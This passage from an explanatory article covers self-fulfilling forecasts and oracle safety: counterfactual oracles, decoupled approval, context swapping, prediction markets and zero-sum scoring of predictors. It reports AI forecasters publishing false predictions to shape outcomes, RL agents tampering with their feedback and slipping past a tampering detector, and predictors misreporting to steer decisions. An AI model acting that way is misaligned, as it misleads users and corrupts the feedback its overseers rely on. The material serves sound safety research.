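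The distinction closely matches the two gradients. Judging a belief by its fit means holding the world fixed and checking whether another belief would match it better, as a stop-gradient does. In the drift example, a forecaster who believes 0.20 knows that the chance is 0.275 and so has reason to change the belief. Only a belief of 0.30 matches the chance that results from it. Judging the act of adopting a belief means also counting what the adoption causes, as the performative gradient does, and by that standard 0.20 scores best.

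Treutlein and Hudson draw the parallel in terms of Greaves's theories. In one causal theory she discusses, the believer deliberates until choice and belief agree, which selects fixed points. An evidential theory treats the choice of a report as evidence about the outcome and selects the performative optimum. The word "causal" can mislead here, because Konek and Levinstein also use causal decision theory to evaluate Emily's act and find that it favours the false belief, since adopting that belief causes the children to come out. A printed forecast also causes its effects, so a forecaster who reasons causally and wants a low loss will choose 0.30 only if it does not regard its report as the cause of the change in the outcome.

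The philosophical argument gives readers a good reason to want forecasts that fit the world. It does not show that training will produce them, because gradient descent changes a model according to its loss, and on recorded events the same report is best by both standards. Even a perfectly rational believer might not forecast honestly, because publishing a number is an act. A model could correctly believe that an event has a 27.5% chance and publish 20% to keep the chance at 27.5%.

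## Training setups in which influence earns nothing

Even with a stop-gradient, selection among models, or a search inside one, can still favour a false report. A stronger safeguard is to change what the forecaster is scored on, so that it cannot raise its score by influencing the outcome, even if it models its influence perfectly and optimises only for its score.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

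Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody sees. Usually the oracle answers, receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, the operators erase the answer instead, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. The response condition fails because the outcomes used for scoring cannot respond to the answers. The best answer is the event's probability given that nobody reads the answer.

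In the drift example that probability is 0.30. Comparing whole models does not restore the incentive, as long as the comparison uses erased forecasts, because 0.30 scores better than 0.20 on days when the forecast is erased. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which no causal path leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward.

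The drawback is that publishing an otherwise accurate prediction can make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6, and only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. In the road example, a counterfactual oracle would always give the self-defeating forecast of 70%.

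Such a forecast is still useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. A bank regulator may well want to know how likely a run is if nobody hears the forecast, but a depositor who has read the forecast needs to know how likely a run is once it has been published.

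Erasures also limit the training data. If the operators erase 1% of answers, they can score only one forecast in a hundred, and users don't see that one. Some questions don't suit the method. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. Users then receive every answer, but the forecasts are only as good as that model.

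The method can fail in several ways. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Suppose the navigation service did this and published the second oracle's forecast of 0.70. The road would be clear whenever the first oracle was scored, so the first oracle would learn to forecast 0. On ordinary days the service would publish that 0, and the road would jam 90% of the time. The method also fails if the oracle can predict which answers will be erased, because it then has no reason to be honest on the others. And if people are used to seeing a forecast, they may react to its absence, and the oracle will learn to predict that reaction.

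### Publishing one report and scoring another

Decoupled approval lets people see every forecast and instead breaks the credit condition. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues designed it for agents that can tamper with their own feedback (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training reinforces only the rated action.

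Suppose the action the agent carries out adds c to whatever rating the supervisor gives. In a policy gradient, the rating multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the rated action. That gradient averages to zero over actions sampled from the policy, because the probabilities always sum to one. Since c is independent of which action the supervisor rates, it adds noise to the update but doesn't change its average. If the supervisor instead rated the action the agent carried out, c would be larger after successful tampering, and training would favour tampering.

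Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Policy gradient on ratings, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
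| Policy gradient on ratings, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector missed. Much of the improvement came from rating each action individually instead of adding up rewards over time. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. A human supervisor would find rating harder, because they would have to judge actions whose results never appear.

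The proof assumes that c is the same for every action the supervisor might rate. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. A self-fulfilling forecast has a similar effect. Publishing 90% for the bank makes a run likely, which improves the score of any second draw near 90%. Decoupling, like retraining, therefore doesn't stop a forecaster that starts at 61% from drifting up to 90%.

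Oesterheld and colleagues explain that the two behave alike because the decoupled update follows, on average, the same gradient as training with a stop-gradient. A trainer who can differentiate the score directly doesn't need decoupling, but it can be useful when the score is discrete or otherwise has no usable gradient.

Decoupling also protects only the training update. A forecaster that always predicts 0.20 will draw 0.20 both times, so its average loss is still lower than that of one that always predicts 0.30. A company that chose between the two by average loss would still pick the first, even though its forecast is false.

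### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to deal with influence on later data. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and after every step each learner moves to the next copy. If a learner sacrifices current performance to improve its environment, the benefit goes to the learner that takes its place, and the two compete when the training program decides which learners to copy. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, the program compares the learners before any of them can return to an environment it has improved.

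Swapping largely worked in the two simple tests. With population-based training, it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners trained without selection, except in a population of ten with copying after every step, where agents in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Ten of the 30 Q-learning agents mostly cooperated without swapping, and none did with it.

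Swapping did not work in the simulated news site. When the program copied the most accurate networks, swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far the users changed. Without copying, it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment, because the copies of the site become so different that the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for another. This is a serious limitation, since a learner has most to gain from changing its surroundings when they can change a lot.

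The method also needs environments that are similar and do not affect one another. A company might find twenty comparable regional markets for a news app, but not twenty copies of a national economy. Swapping also has no effect on direct influence over the predicted event. In the drift example, the forecaster benefits from reporting 0.20 in the same round, before it has moved.

### Markets of many small forecasters

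If many forecasters share control of the published number, each has little influence to exploit. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simplified prediction market in which every trader submits a probability and the market publishes a weighted average. That average affects the event, but each trader is scored on their own probability.

In a Nash equilibrium, the limit on a trader's error is the limit for a lone forecaster multiplied by the trader's weight. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier loss, a trader with weight w whose best report p lies strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

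p − q = w × f′ × (p − ½),

where q is the event's true probability after publication and f′ is the slope of the response function at the published average. With equal traders, the drift example works out as follows:

| Number of traders | Published forecast | True probability | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.275 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.260 | 0.290 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.293 | 0.298 | 0.5 |
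| 100 | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.05 |

This weakens the credit condition without removing it, and one large trader can undo the benefit. Suppose one trader has half the weight and thousands of tiny ones share the rest. The large trader reports about 0.266, the small ones report 0.295, and the market publishes 0.280. The event then happens with probability 0.295, so the small traders are right and the market's forecast is too low. Oesterheld and colleagues note that readers might do better following the small traders, but if everyone did so, the event would respond to those forecasts instead of the average.

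The traders must also have separate interests. If one company trained all hundred to minimise their combined loss, they would act as a single forecaster and report 0.20. A market can still reach a harmful fixed point, since a hundred small traders could agree on a 90% chance of a bank run and all be right. The result assumes that every trader knows the response function and submits only one report. Oesterheld and colleagues do not investigate whether an equilibrium exists, and they leave repeated trading to future work.

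### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson found a way to cancel the reward for influence rather than only reduce it. Each predictor's score is its ordinary score minus its rivals' average score on the same outcome. These adjusted scores add up to zero, so the predictors play a *zero-sum* game.

The drift example shows why this works. Suppose one forecaster publishes 0.20 while a rival privately predicts 0.30. The event then happens on 27.5% of days, and the expected losses are 0.205 for the first forecaster and 0.200 for the rival. By publishing 0.20 instead of 0.30, the first forecaster has lowered its own loss by 0.005, but it has lowered the rival's by 0.010 and so falls behind. In general, the difference between two Brier losses is

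(p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)²,

because the unpredictability part, q(1 − q), is the same for both and cancels. (Subtracting a group's mean reward in reinforcement learning cancels it in the same way.) The credit condition fails because every rival shares the benefit of an easier outcome.

Competition alone does not prevent a harmful self-fulfilling forecast. Two accurate forecasters tie whether both predict 10% or both predict 90%, so neither has a reason to prefer the outcome in which the bank survives. Hudson therefore has the predictors make *conditional* predictions, which state what will happen under each action the decision-maker could take. A forecast affects the outcome through people's responses to it, so fixing the response in advance removes that effect. The decision-maker then chooses the action with the best predicted outcome.

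With a single predictor, conditional predictions create a new problem. Hudson illustrates it with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is accurate for these patients, because 20% die if the forecast is above 70% and 90% die otherwise. The table shows three ways of forecasting. In the last two, the unit drops the 70% rule and picks whichever option has the lower predicted mortality.

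| What the predictor reports | Extra care? | Patients who die | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast: 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| Honest conditional forecasts: 90% without care, 20% with it | Yes | 20% | 0.16 |
| False conditional forecasts: 90% without care, 95% with it | No | 90% | 0.09 |

A forecast of 70% has the lowest expected loss of any single number. Conditional forecasts do not help, because the predictor does best by misreporting what the care would do. The false report goes unpenalized, since nobody finds out what the care would have done. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. With one predictor, no *symmetric* scoring rule lets the decision-maker always take the best action. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so they do not depend on what the decision-maker wants.

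### Hudson's two theorems

The main theorem shows that two predictors are enough to avoid this result. The decision-maker takes the most favourable prediction for each action and picks the action with the best one. Suppose both predictors in the intensive-care example claim that 95% of patients die with extra care. The unit withholds care and the predictors score equally. If either one instead reported the true figure of 20%, the unit would give the care and the honest predictor would outscore its rival by 0.75², or about 0.56. Making a bad option look good fails too. If one predictor claims that only 10% die without care, the unit withholds it, 90% die, and an honest rival wins by 0.64.

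The general proof uses the same idea. An honest predictor never has a negative expected score, whatever the decision-maker does, because no rival can be more accurate. All the scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium everyone's expected score must be zero. If a lie changes the decision, some predictor could get a positive expected score by telling the truth, so this is not an equilibrium. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and all predictions about that action are true.

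Predictions about actions not taken can still be false. Hudson gives a rule that makes honesty the strictly best strategy for those predictions too, by choosing actions on which the predictors disagree. But with even slight errors in the predictions, the rule would pick actions at random. A more practical remedy is to choose randomly among several acceptable actions. This rewards honesty about all of them and never requires the decision-maker to try a disastrous one.

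The uniqueness theorem shows that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve these results for any decision-maker preferences only if it consists of a predictor's own proper score minus the average of its rivals' scores, plus at most a term that depends only on the rivals' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional predictions are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem does not rule out asymmetric rules. For example, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that a decision-maker can identify the best action by rewarding an expert according to how well things turn out. But this requires a measure of how good each outcome is, which is one of the hardest things to specify for powerful AI systems.

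### Shared beliefs and other conditions

Both theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one is badly informed, a better-informed rival can gain by steering the decision towards actions whose outcomes the other predicts least accurately. Suppose the second predictor in the intensive-care example wrongly puts the chance of death at 50% with care and 40% without it. If the first predictor is honest, the unit gives the care, and the first predictor wins by (0.50 − 0.20)² = 0.09. If it instead lies about care, claiming that 95% die with it and 90% without it, the most favourable prediction is the second predictor's 40% without care, so the unit withholds care and most of the patients die. The first predictor then wins by (0.40 − 0.90)² = 0.25.

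Two copies of the same model should have similar beliefs, and Hudson considers the assumption less worrying when the predictors are copies. Hudson still lists theory for predictors with different information as a priority for future work.

The method also requires a detailed list of actions. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence what the diner orders there. More detail makes the list longer, but the decision-maker can search it by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking for predictions about each half, so the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. If a predictor first predicts which action the decision-maker will take, a single comparison between that action and all the others is enough.

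### The experiment with eight actions

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in the artificial environment from the previous section, where a simulated user uses a model's predictions to choose among eight actions. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities of the eight outcomes. Hudson trained the predictors on the logarithmic score and let gradients flow through the user's choice, so training would reward manipulation unless the objective prevented it.

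One group of models trained without any safeguard. In a second group, each model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. A third group used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two different predictions from the same model, and trained each prediction against the other.

The unprotected models became more accurate on the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the user's utility levelled off. Both zero-sum versions kept improving on both measures, and the user's utility kept rising. Hudson explains that manipulation reinforces itself because the more wrong a model is about an action, the more it gains from keeping the user away from it. The gradient also discourages corrections that would make the user more likely to choose that action.

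In the second experiment, which started with models that had already learned to manipulate, competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the gradient through the user's choice. The two methods produce nearly the same updates because competition multiplies the influence term by the difference between the two models' losses, which is zero when their predictions are identical. The dropout version did better than either, though only its advantage over removing the gradient was statistically significant. In the published paper, Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the model with the more accurate prediction for an action gains if the user takes that action. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, more than two predictors, or the average prediction for each action.

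This toy setting did not test a model that searches for reports with a good expected score, which is the case where zero-sum scoring has the clearest advantage over a stop-gradient. Under zero-sum scoring with shared beliefs, such a model would gain nothing by influencing the outcome.

Hudson called for tests in more complex environments, preferably with real-world data, but there seems to have been little direct follow-up. Developers of language-model forecasters have mostly trained them on questions that had already been resolved, so there was no influence to cancel. In October 2026, *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* still listed performativity among the fundamental problems with using an AI system as an oracle.
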